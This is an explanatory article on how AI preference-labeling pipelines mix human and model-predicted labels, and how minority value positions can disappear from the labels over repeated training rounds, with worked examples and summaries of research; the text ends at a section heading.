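# Keeping AI Value-Labeling Pipelines Anchored to Fresh Human Judgments

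## How a value-labeling pipeline works

AI developers use a value-labeling pipeline to turn judgments about good and bad answers into training data. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This makes them fluent and knowledgeable, but not reliably helpful or safe. So developers add another stage, in which people compare two answers to the same question and developers train the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the name has become a little misleading because models now supply many of the judgments.

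Each recorded judgment is a label. A *human label* is a person's judgment of a specific item, such as which of two answers is better. A *predicted label* is a model's estimate of the judgment a person or group would give, used in place of a human label. A *reflected label* represents a person's or group's judgment after time, information or discussion. Reflected labels can come from people or from a model's predictions, and the difference matters because a predicted one is a guess about the outcome of a discussion that didn't take place.

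The running example is invented, including its figures. A dying patient's family asks an assistant not to tell the patient the prognosis. Suppose that 90 percent of people think the assistant should tell the patient and 10 percent think it should respect the family's request. The 10 percent hold a *minority position*, meaning a judgment that a small share of people hold on an item. These people might come from every part of the population, so a minority position is not the same as the view of a demographic minority.

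Suppose that after several rounds of training, the labels on this question split 99 to 1, while people still split 90 to 10. This is *narrowing*, in which positions that people still hold gradually disappear from the labels over successive rounds, so the labels vary less than people's judgments do.

### One round

A round begins with choosing items, each usually a question with two candidate answers. In this example, answer A tells the patient and answer B follows the family's wish. Models write most of the answers. Developers prefer answers from a recent version of the model in training because comparisons of these work better than comparisons of other models' answers, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF.

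People, mostly working for outside vendors, then label some of the items. They often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers commonly reduce to a choice of one answer over the other. Some judgments are already lost at this step. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of models from NVIDIA, the developers started with 40,000 human-labeled comparisons and removed the roughly 4,000 in which annotators had found the two answers about equally good.

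A model predicts the labels for the remaining items. In the simplest version, developers give a language model the question and both answers and have it pick one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early and influential case, adds a written principle to the prompt, and the model picks the answer that better fits the principle. The *human share* is the fraction of labels in a training round that people gave.

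Developers next train a *reward model* on both sorts of label. It learns to score answers, and developers use its scores to train the assistant. In the next round, the new assistant writes the candidate answers, the reward model helps to pick the items, and either may supply predicted labels. A pipeline is a *labeling loop* when predicted labels train the model that predicts the next round of labels. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys these pipelines, including Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them.

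*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a real labeling loop built at the company Skywork. The first stage ran for eight rounds and gathered about a million comparisons. People labeled a "gold" set and language models labeled a "silver" set. In each round the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, identified the gold comparisons it got wrong, and drew similar comparisons from a large pool. Language models then labeled those, guided by human-labeled examples in the prompt. A second stage went through tens of millions of further comparisons with no people involved, and the team trained its main reward models on the resulting 26 million.

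In that second stage, when the preference in the source data conflicted with the models' judgments, the pipeline could send the comparison back to a language model for a new label or drop it. For one experimental model, the team put dropped comparisons back with the preference reversed. Discarding or changing the original label makes sense if it was a mistake about whether some code runs. But on the prognosis question, a sincere label from the 10 percent would look like the same sort of mistake. The team did tag comparisons by how controversial they were, and gave annotators guidelines to match. But the benchmarks they used measure things like helpfulness, correctness and safety, not whether minority positions survive.

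### Why developers use predictions

The obvious reason to label with a model instead of people is price. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for a model's.

Labeling with a judge model is also faster than collecting human labels. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human preference data delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and developers use the first batches largely to sort out the instructions. They have to book annotators weeks ahead for fields in high demand, such as mathematics. If the data arrive before the training team is ready for them, they become outdated. A developer with a judge model can relabel everything whenever the instructions change.

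The case for prediction is even stronger for reflected labels. To find out what people think about the prognosis question after reflection, a developer would have to give them something to read about end-of-life care, let them talk to people who disagree, and perhaps ask them again the next day. This would take hours per person for a single item. A model can predict a reflected label with as little compute as any other label, but that doesn't make the prediction right.

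Quality is another argument for AI labels. People get tired, misread and contradict each other, and Song cites findings that annotators agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks to give a reward model much to learn from. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. This is a reasonable guide when one answer is better, but a worse one for values, because part of what looks like noise is the 10 percent minority. A judge model that picks answer A every time on the prognosis question has no noise, but its labels leave out the minority position.

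Model predictions alone may not be enough, even for judging ordinary answer quality. When Liu and colleagues tested the first round of the Skywork pipeline, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. The version with human curation scored 2.3 points above the starting model. Lambert also describes later studies in which the best results came from sending the hard items to people and most of the others to models. This leaves open which items count as hard. A question may not count if the model is confident but one person in ten disagrees.

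### From comparisons to a single score

Reward models need numbers, and comparisons are not numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out from a statistician's point of view. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

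P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

If 90 percent of labels favor telling the patient, the two scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. This gap reflects the size of the split but not the kind. Nine people who are sure the patient should be told and one who is sure of the opposite produce a gap of 2.2. So do ten people who all lean toward telling the patient but each choose the other answer one time in ten, through doubt or inattention. Only the first group disagrees about what families may ask for. The scores also don't show whether the people who chose against telling the patient side with the family on other questions.

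A common statistical fix for this problem gives each annotator a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the difference in scores. Annotators whose choices follow the shared scores get a high β. But an annotator who consistently and thoughtfully sides with the family gets a low or even negative β, so the model represents a moral view as poor reliability. Other researchers fit separate rewards for individuals or groups, which comes closer to what is needed. Liu, Shi and Sun see the central difficulty as deciding, before choosing a formula, whether the target is the average person, a subgroup, an individual or some compromise among them.

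Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out their reasoning before they judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites work in which they generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. They do not obviously help with disagreement. The one behind *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then scores each for helpfulness and produces one ranking.

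### Items, labels and answers

Three different things can lose variety in such a pipeline, and it is easy to run them together.

Sensible budgeting can narrow the set of items so that people never see certain questions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the information in a new comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that answer A wins (it also depends on how much the two answers differ). An even split gives 0.25, a 90–10 split 0.09, and a 99–1 split about 0.01. A developer who spends a limited budget on the most informative comparisons therefore sends people the evenly divided questions first. Once the reward model has drifted to 99–1 on the prognosis question, the developer will hardly ever send that question back to people, although their fresh answers would reveal the drift.

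The Skywork pipeline uses a different selection rule. For each human-labeled comparison that the reward model gets wrong, it retrieves up to eight similar ones, but only one if the model gets the comparison right with 95 percent confidence. A human label that disagrees with the reward model therefore gets more attention, but from language models rather than from more people.

The assistant's answers can also narrow, even when the labels are faithful. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the starting model. A constant, τ, sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score. If an assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B, and A scores 2.2 higher, then with τ at 1 it ends up giving A nine times for each B, just like the population.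 With τ at 0.1, the odds are 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion to one. *Nemotron-Cascade* removes the penalty entirely, and without it the optimum is to give the top-scoring answer every time.

The labels in this calculation never changed. Song calls the general pattern mode collapse, in which training concentrates on a narrow set of preferred responses. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrasing in research papers, starts from a similar hypothesis, that a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the trained model.

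A uniform answer is not always a fault. A hospital assistant has to do one thing or the other, and its developer may well want it to do the same thing every time. The labels, however, should record what people think, including the one in ten who object. Narrowing, as defined above, is about the labels. A smaller range of questions or answers matters mainly because it can narrow the labels. People cannot label a question that nobody asks them, and they cannot prefer answer B if the assistant has stopped writing it.

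### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about how they mix human and predicted labels, and most of what is public comes from open models. *Nemotron-Cascade* is one of the more precisely documented cases. Its reward model was trained on 82,000 comparisons, of which about 46,000 (roughly 56 percent) came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two human-labeled datasets that NVIDIA has released. For the rest, the developers had one model answer a slightly off-topic version of the question and marked that answer as the worse one, so no one judged these comparisons individually. The labels across the full set mostly reflect how helpful or correct an answer is, rather than what people value.

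*Nemotron 3 Nano* combined HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reused the same mixture in March 2026, so a new model may not use new human judgments.

Among other open datasets, the model-labeled ones are much larger than the human-labeled ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* analyzed 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 270,000 from the Tülu 3 mixture, both rated by OpenAI models, alongside 7,000 and 22,000 human-labeled comparisons from parts of the HelpSteer sets. The example answers that models learn to imitate have shifted even further toward machine-written text. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA refreshed its chat examples with responses from newer Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

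Much less is public about the leading closed laboratories. Lambert writes that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still pay for it. But in *Preference Data* he also writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Business reporting adds little. *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, by Palazzolo, notes that customers of the big labeling firms have cut their spending at times, but those firms also sell solved mathematics and coding problems, so their sales are weak evidence of demand for preference labels.

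Even a published human share would not show how many people judged each item, which matters for the prognosis question. With one human label per item, the minority position appears on about one such item in ten. It is the only label on those items, so nothing in the data distinguishes it from a mistake.

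## How minority positions disappear from the labels

The labels on the prognosis question can go from 90–10 to 99–1, or to 100–0, without anyone changing their mind. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because a labeling model always outputs its most likely label, or because a filter discards labels that conflict with a reward model's scores. These causes act at very different speeds, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

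Most of the relevant research concerns generated images and text rather than value labels. Its best-known result is model collapse, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result as follows. Models trained on the output of earlier models get worse, and the tails of the original distribution (its rare cases) disappear. Minority positions are rare cases in this sense.

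### Chance

Suppose a round collects 20 labels on the prognosis question. Each label favors answer A with probability 0.9, so all 20 favor it with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If all 20 do, another batch of labels from people would probably bring the minority position back. In a loop with no human labels, the position can't return, because the next predictor learns from those 20 labels, none of which favor answer B, and never predicts it.

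A minority position can disappear from the labels even when the first draw overrepresents it and the loop adds no bias. Suppose each predictor learns the exact split in the last round's labels and draws 20 new ones at random in that proportion. If 3 of the 20 favored the family, which is the minority position, each label in the next round has a 15 percent chance of doing so. Averaged over all possible runs, the minority share stays at its original 10 percent. In any single run, though, the share drifts until it reaches 0 or 100 percent, and then it stays there. For the average to remain at 10 percent, the minority position must eventually disappear in 90 percent of runs and replace the majority position in the other 10 percent. A developer who tracked only the average share across thousands of such questions would see a steady 10 percent throughout.

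How quickly a minority position disappears depends on the number of labels in each round. If p is the position's current share of the labels, p(1 − p) measures how divided they are, and with n labels per round its expected value shrinks by a fraction 1/n each round. It halves in about 14 rounds with 20 labels and in about 700 with 1,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for simple statistical models of text. The time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data, so forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples.

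It isn't obvious whether a value-labeling pipeline is in the fast case or the slow one. A reward model doesn't learn each question separately. It may treat the prognosis question much like hundreds of others about patients and families, in which case the labels on all of them help preserve the minority's view. But if people who side with the family here have reasons that don't carry over to other questions, the model can learn their view only from the two labels they can expect in a batch of 20.

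The loop above is also harsher than most real ones because each round's labels replace the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that much of the early work assumed new data replace old, and find that collapse doesn't occur when both accumulate. Seddik and colleagues prove that, in their model of text, collapse is unavoidable when training uses only synthetic data, but avoidable when real data are mixed in and the synthetic part stays below a maximum. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a broader objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. These points seem to hold for labels too. If a developer keeps the original human labels in the training set, adding new labels dilutes them without removing them entirely.

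In another respect, the loop understates the problem, because it assumes that the predictor has no bias of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. The researchers gave each one prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply. Llama-based reward models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. In one pair from a single developer, trained on the same preferences, the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored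 "Love" highest.

A leaning like this compounds with each round of the loop. Suppose the predictor tilts slightly toward answer A, telling the patient, and each round multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.1. The odds start at 9 to 1 and reach about 23 to 1 after ten rounds, which leaves the minority position with 4 percent of the labels. Using more labels per round doesn't prevent this loss, because it comes from the predictor's tilt rather than from chance.

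### Taking the most likely label

Most labeling models give the likelier answer instead of drawing at random. On the prognosis question, that is answer A every time, even if the model has learned that people split 90 to 10. The minority position disappears from that item's labels in a single round, however many labels the developer collects, and a position held by 49 percent of people would disappear just as fast.

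This looks like a defect, but it's the best strategy for a model whose goal is to match people's answers. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a short proof. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A, and q the probability that the model gives it. The chance that the model matches a randomly chosen person is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Expected agreement changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half, so agreement is highest when q is 1. In the running example, always answering A matches 90 percent of people, while reproducing the true split matches only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A developer who compares two labeling models by how often they agree with single human labels will therefore choose the one that erases the minority over the one that represents it accurately.

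*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when such labels go back into training. Its opening example is a set of photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that gives the most likely label labels them all as nurses, which skews the next dataset further toward nurses. A model that samples labels in proportion to its predicted probabilities labels two thirds of them as nurses, so the proportions in the dataset stay the same. The prognosis question has the same structure, because the model's input includes the question and the answers but nothing about the person judging them.

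They also proved a limit on the damage. Each round adds m new human-labeled examples and k model-labeled ones. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's labels can depart, on average, from the split in its own training data. Then, however many rounds pass, the model's labels stay within

δ × (m + k) / m

of the original human split, provided that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. If half the new labels are human, the multiplier is 2. A predictor that samples well, with a δ of one percentage point, can then cost the minority position at most 2 of its 10 points. For a predictor that always picks answer A, δ is at least 10 points and the limit is at least 20, which is more than the minority position has to lose. The guarantee is then worthless.

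Their experiments used images and text, not value labels, and the size of δ mattered a great deal. In one, they trained an image classifier on a set of pictures, half of which showed dogs, and added 5,000 examples a round for 90 rounds. Even when the model labeled 80 percent of the new examples, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 points. Dogs are fairly easy to recognize, so the model had little need to guess. Classifiers that fit their training examples very closely, including the odd ones, can also behave somewhat like samplers, even though they always output their top choice.

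In another experiment, a model labeled who was doing what in photos. For activities where people had labeled about 70 percent of the subjects female, the first model labeled 90 percent female. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and 95 percent when it supplied half. Raising the human share from a fifth to a half hardly helped, because most of the increase came in the first step, from about 70 to 90 percent. For activities where most subjects were male, the share labeled male rose, so an overall count of men and women could hide much of the change.

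The text experiment generated sentences from GPT-2, a small language model, in two ways. One was close to random sampling, and the other, beam search, looks for the most likely sentence. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded their predicted limit. Under beam search, toxic sentences fell to 11.5 percent of outputs, compared with 23 percent of the human-written text. A developer might welcome that, but the same process would also make unusual moral views rarer.

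Training the model for five times as long, so that it overfitted its data and behaved more like a sampler, reduced the final quotation count under beam search to 0.8. It also made the model far worse at predicting text it hadn't seen. The problem is easier to fix for labels. A developer can sample them, or store the predicted probability as a *soft label* instead. A Bradley-Terry model trained toward 0.9 for answer A learns the same score gap of 2.2 as one trained on nine labels for A and one for B, without the random variation that sampling adds.

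Developers use soft labels. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere trained a reward model on about 4 million comparisons relabeled by a group of reward models, then on about 350,000 of higher quality. Some soft labels in the smaller set reflected how strongly people preferred an answer. But for comparisons that the developers regarded as gold-standard, they fixed the label at 0.999, or at 0.5 for a tie, so those labels could not represent a 90–10 split. Neither sampling nor soft labels will preserve a minority position if the model's probabilities are wrong.

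### Selection

Developers usually train only on the model outputs that score well, which also removes variety. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed this effect mathematically for image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is a service like Midjourney, where users choose one of four images to enlarge. The enlarged images end up in public datasets used to train later models.

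In one model, a generator produces K candidates and a chooser picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next generator trains only on the picks. The average of e^r then rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection ends only when all the remaining outputs have the same top score.

With very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales, so after t rounds the probability is proportional to its starting value times e^(tr). The earlier formula for training an assistant was the starting probability times e^(r/τ), so t rounds of picking favorites have the same effect as training with τ = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to τ = 0.1, the setting that produced odds of 3.5 billion to one for a pair of answers that began even.

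Using fewer candidates slows the loss of the minority answer only slightly. Suppose a model gives answer A, which favors telling the patient, 90 percent of the time and answer B, which favors the family, the other 10 percent. If the chooser sees two answers at a time, both are A in 81 percent of pairs, both are B in 1 percent, and 18 percent are mixed. With a reward gap of 2.2, the chooser picks B in one mixed pair out of ten. Answer B therefore makes up 1 + 1.8, or 2.8 percent, of the next training set. After two more rounds, it falls to about 0.1 percent.

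Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories such as planes and dogs. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability a separate classifier assigned to an image being a plane, the model was producing almost nothing but planes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the category. The proportions still drifted steadily apart, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even.

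Minority positions can disappear when a pipeline keeps or discards labels according to how well they fit a reward model. Suppose the model gives position A a probability of 90 percent and position B 10 percent, and the pipeline samples labels at those rates. If a filter then keeps each label with the probability the model gives it, 90 percent of the A labels survive but only 10 percent of the B labels, so the ratio of A to B rises from 9:1 to 81:1. If the developer trains the next reward model on the surviving labels, samples new labels from it, and filters them with that new model, the ratio reaches 6,561:1. The minority position falls from 10 percent of labels to about 0.015 percent in two rounds, even though every predicted label was a fair sample from the model that produced it.

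Real filters tend to be blunter. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes an iterative pipeline for training reward models that judge answers about images as well as text. Several existing reward models vote on how strong each recorded preference is. Among the labels the vote goes against, the pipeline reverses the half with the strongest opposition. It then keeps the labels that agree with the reward model being trained and sends the rest to other models, which relabel them by majority vote. A sincere label for the family's wish would have to get past all of these models. Like the second stage of the Skywork pipeline, this pipeline cannot tell such a label from a mistake.

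*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of people's preferences between images, treats minority labels as harmful and proposes a training method that resists their influence. The method still performs reasonably well when the researchers reverse as many as 30 percent of the labels. This is a good test of robustness to errors, because the reversed labels are deliberate errors. But a method that can withstand 30 percent of labels being reversed can also suppress the sincere judgments of a 10 percent minority.

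Ferbach's model has a single reward throughout, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) examines what happens when selection alternates between several.

### How much predicted opinions vary

Sampling protects minority positions only if models capture roughly how divided people are. The best direct evidence, from comparisons with opinion surveys, is discouraging.

Li and colleagues took two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens. The questions were about when the law should permit abortion and what to do about unauthorized immigrants. They sorted about 6,500 respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, then asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each subgroup. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option instead of collecting answers, so the narrowness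 they found is in the predictions themselves, and sampling wouldn't remove it.

The measure was the share of subgroups in which a single answer took more than 95 percent.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | less concentrated than the larger models |

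Real subgroups are more divided than the table suggests. The average subgroup has only about 16 respondents, and many must have one or two, which leaves little room for disagreement. On abortion, two answers drawn at random from the same subgroup match 70 percent of the time if every subgroup counts equally, but only 44 percent if larger ones count for more. The gap between models and people is therefore probably wider than it appears, even on abortion, where the two smaller Llama models look about as varied as people. Li and colleagues also point out that the 95 percent cutoff is arbitrary, and that the models look more uniform than people across the whole range.

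Adding detail to the prompt can make a model's answers more varied without making them accurate. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose, which half of respondents had picked. When the prompt gave all four traits, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23 percent had picked. These are old models and only two questions from one country, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current systems.

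Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested whether models get the links between opinions right. They gave 28 models demographic descriptions of people and 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, another long-running US survey, then measured how well a person's answers to some questions predicted their answers to others. The models' simulated people were substantially more predictable than real ones, and their opinions fell more neatly along one main dimension. This suggests that models underrepresent people with unusual combinations of views, such as someone who sides with the family on the prognosis but is otherwise a firm believer in patients' rights, though it doesn't measure the spread of answers on a single question.

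Training on predicted preferences can also make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adapted two small open models to new kinds of task, such as summarizing news articles after learning from summaries of Reddit posts. To get preference labels for the new task, they had a larger model write answers and automatically marked each one as better than the existing answer. An AI judge preferred summaries from Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on these model-written answers to the human reference 83 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent after fine-tuning on the original news summaries. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles, and found that training on the predicted preferences caused mode collapse.

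This experiment was a single pass with no loop, and it concerned the quality of summaries rather than values. It measured variety in the answers, not in the preference labels, which could not vary because the rule always marked the larger model's answer as better. But the score the team was watching went up, which shows why a developer might not notice a problem.

### Agreement with groups and with minorities

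Some evidence points the other way. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three models label comments and emails from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They used three prompts for each dataset and collected 75,223 model labels. The datasets recorded which groups the human annotators belonged to, so the researchers could check whether the models agreed more with some groups than others.

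Brown and colleagues found that models labeling data mostly did not favor any one demographic group. The estimated chance of agreement with any group was between 46 and 55 percent, and the favored group changed from dataset to dataset. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much the annotators disagreed with each other was by far the best predictor of whether the models agreed with them. The study concludes that underrepresenting the views of particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

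That is evidence against the common worry that model labels are simply the labels of the demographic majority, but it is much weaker evidence that minority positions are preserved. Suppose that in every demographic group, 10 percent of people would respect the family's request and 90 percent would pick answer A. A model that always picks A agrees with 90 percent of each group, so its labels show no demographic gap even though they leave out the minority position entirely.

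The finding about disagreement doesn't show whether the model always gives the majority label or samples faithfully from the range of human labels, because either kind of model would agree with fewer people when people are divided. To find out which it does, a researcher would have to collect repeated labels from the model on divided items and compare their spread with that of the annotators' labels. Some of the disagreement may also come from ambiguous comments rather than different values.

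Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did find consistent group differences, using seven open reward models and survey questions on politics, science and personal relationships. The method turns each reward model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution and measures how close it is to each group's distribution. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order, and for income groups it was 0.91. The results can differ from Brown's because judging whether a comment is rude is a different task from stating a political opinion. If Elle is right, though, the majority votes among models that some pipelines use won't cancel out the models' leanings, because the models share them.

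### Loops that run for several rounds

Few experiments run a value-labeling loop for several rounds. The closest examples were designed to improve performance, mostly on tasks where it is fairly clear what a good answer is. One is the Skywork pipeline. Another, in *DT2IT-MRM*, repeatedly cleans its preference data and retrains the reward model on it. In *Fake it till You Make It* (2025), a paper on image generation, each round updates a reward model using the latest generator's images, and the reward model then labels pairs for the next generator. The reward model improved every round, but by less in later rounds.

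A model can steadily become more accurate while the range of its labels narrows severely. Taori and Hashimoto's dog classifier became more accurate over 90 rounds because its dataset was growing, even as its labels became more skewed. Accuracy is even less reassuring on value questions, because a model can raise its match with individual people from 82 to 90 percent by dropping the minority position altogether.

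A team could test this directly by collecting 20 human labels on each of 200 value questions, running a labeling loop for five or ten rounds, and checking after every round how much of each minority position is left. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, the 4,000 labels would cost at least $4,000. Twenty labels are too few to measure the split precisely on any single question, but across 200 questions they would be enough to distinguish a loop that keeps most of its minority labels from one that loses half of them.

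## How large the share of human labels must be

The most direct way to keep a labeling loop from narrowing is to add fresh human labels in every round. Fresh labels are ones that people give for the current round and that the model in training has not produced or influenced. No fixed minimum share, such as 10 or 30 percent, is always enough, because the share a developer needs depends on how strongly the predictor favors the majority.

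### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, not a description of a real pipeline. Let p be the share of people who hold a position, h the human share of each round's labels, and k the factor by which the predictor shrinks the position. If the position has a share s of this round's labels, it will have a share ks of the next round's predicted labels and a share p of the next round's human labels. Its share of all the labels in the next round is then

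hp + (1 − h)ks

The share stops changing when this equals s, which happens at

hp / (1 − (1 − h)k)

On the prognosis question, 10 percent of people side with the family, so p is 0.10. Suppose the predictor reproduces only four fifths of that position's share each round, so k is 0.8. The position then settles near 3.6 percent of labels if h is 0.1, 6.8 percent if h is 0.3, and 8.3 percent if h is 0.5. At h = 0.1, the gap between the position's current share and its final share halves about every two rounds.

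| Shrink factor k | Settles at, h = 0.1 | Settles at, h = 0.3 | Settles at, h = 0.5 | Human share needed to keep 9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 6.9% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 82% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 90% |

A human share of 10 percent preserves nearly all of the position in the top row but only about a third of it when k is 0.8, so no ratio is safe unless the developer knows the predictor's bias.

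The mechanisms that remove minority positions have very different values of k. A predictor that multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.1 has a k of about 0.92. Training only on the winner of two sampled answers gave 0.28 in the earlier example, and filtering labels by a reward model's own probabilities gave 0.12. A predictor that always outputs the most likely label has a k of 0, which leaves only the minority labels that people supply. With filters, k falls as the minority position gets rarer, so the true settling point is lower than the one the formula gives.

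Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with photos of activities allows a rough check of the formula. In one group of activities, the first model cut the male share of labels from about 30 to 10 percent, so k was about one third. With that value, the formula predicts a final female share of 97 percent when the human share is a fifth, and 94 percent when it is a half. The experiment gave 97 and 95 percent. The match may be partly luck, since k probably changed during the experiment, but it suggests the formula isn't too crude to be useful.

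### Share, weight, number and freshness

People often confuse the human share with the weight on human labels in the loss (the total error that training tries to minimize), the absolute number of human labels, or how many of them are fresh. Suppose a round uses 1,000 human labels and 9,000 predicted ones, for a human share of 10 percent. The weight on human labels is also 10 percent if every label counts equally, but it rises to 50 percent if each human label counts nine times as much as a predicted one. The absolute number of human labels is 1,000 under either weighting. Those 1,000 may be fresh, or the developer may have kept them from the first round.

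When the share of human labels differs from the weight on them, h in the formula is the weight, so raising the weight from 10 to 50 percent moves the settling point from 3.6 to 8.3 percent without any new labels. But the higher weight doesn't make 1,000 labels as precise as 5,000, and precision matters more when the predictor has little bias.

With no bias, k is 1 and the position's average share returns to 10 percent for any h above zero. The human share h then affects only how much the position's share varies around that average. With 1,000 labels per round on the question, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points when h is 0.1 and 1.1 points when h is 0.5. With 20 labels per round, these figures rise to about 14 and 8 points. When the standard deviation is 14 points and the average is only 10 percent, the position will often have no labels.

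### Replacing and accumulating data

Most of the theory about these quantities comes from research on generated data, and its conclusions depend on what happens to old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyzes replacement, where each model trains only on samples from the model before it. In the simplest example, which estimates the average of a bell curve, each round adds random error in inverse proportion to its sample size. The total error therefore grows without limit if the sample size stays the same, but never exceeds twice the error from the original real data if the sample size doubles each round. More generally, to keep the error bounded, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the estimates have substantial bias.

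This is easier with predicted labels than with generated text, because soft labels have the same effect as unlimited samples. Soft labels don't correct the predictor's bias, though.

Accumulating data protects much better against chance. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) study estimates of a discrete distribution, such as the split of answers to a multiple-choice question. If a developer computes the shares from every sample collected so far and all batches are the same size, one of their bounds on the expected squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value for the first batch, even if no more real samples arrive. The labels therefore stay near the first batch's split, and if that batch missed the minority position, accumulation preserves the omission.

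When the predictor is biased, accumulating batches mainly slows the decline of the minority position. Suppose k is 0.8 and people label only the first batch. After nine rounds of predicted labels, the minority position has 1.3 percent of the training labels if each batch replaces the last, and 6.7 percent if all batches stay. Both figures keep falling. If people instead label the same share h of every new batch, the minority position eventually settles at the same share in both loops, but takes much longer to do so in the accumulating one.

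Retained human labels also can't fully replace fresh ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares resampling from a fixed set of real data to the bootstrap, a statistical technique that reuses one sample many times. The bootstrap is useful for estimating uncertainty, but it can't add information that the sample didn't contain.

### The best weight on real data

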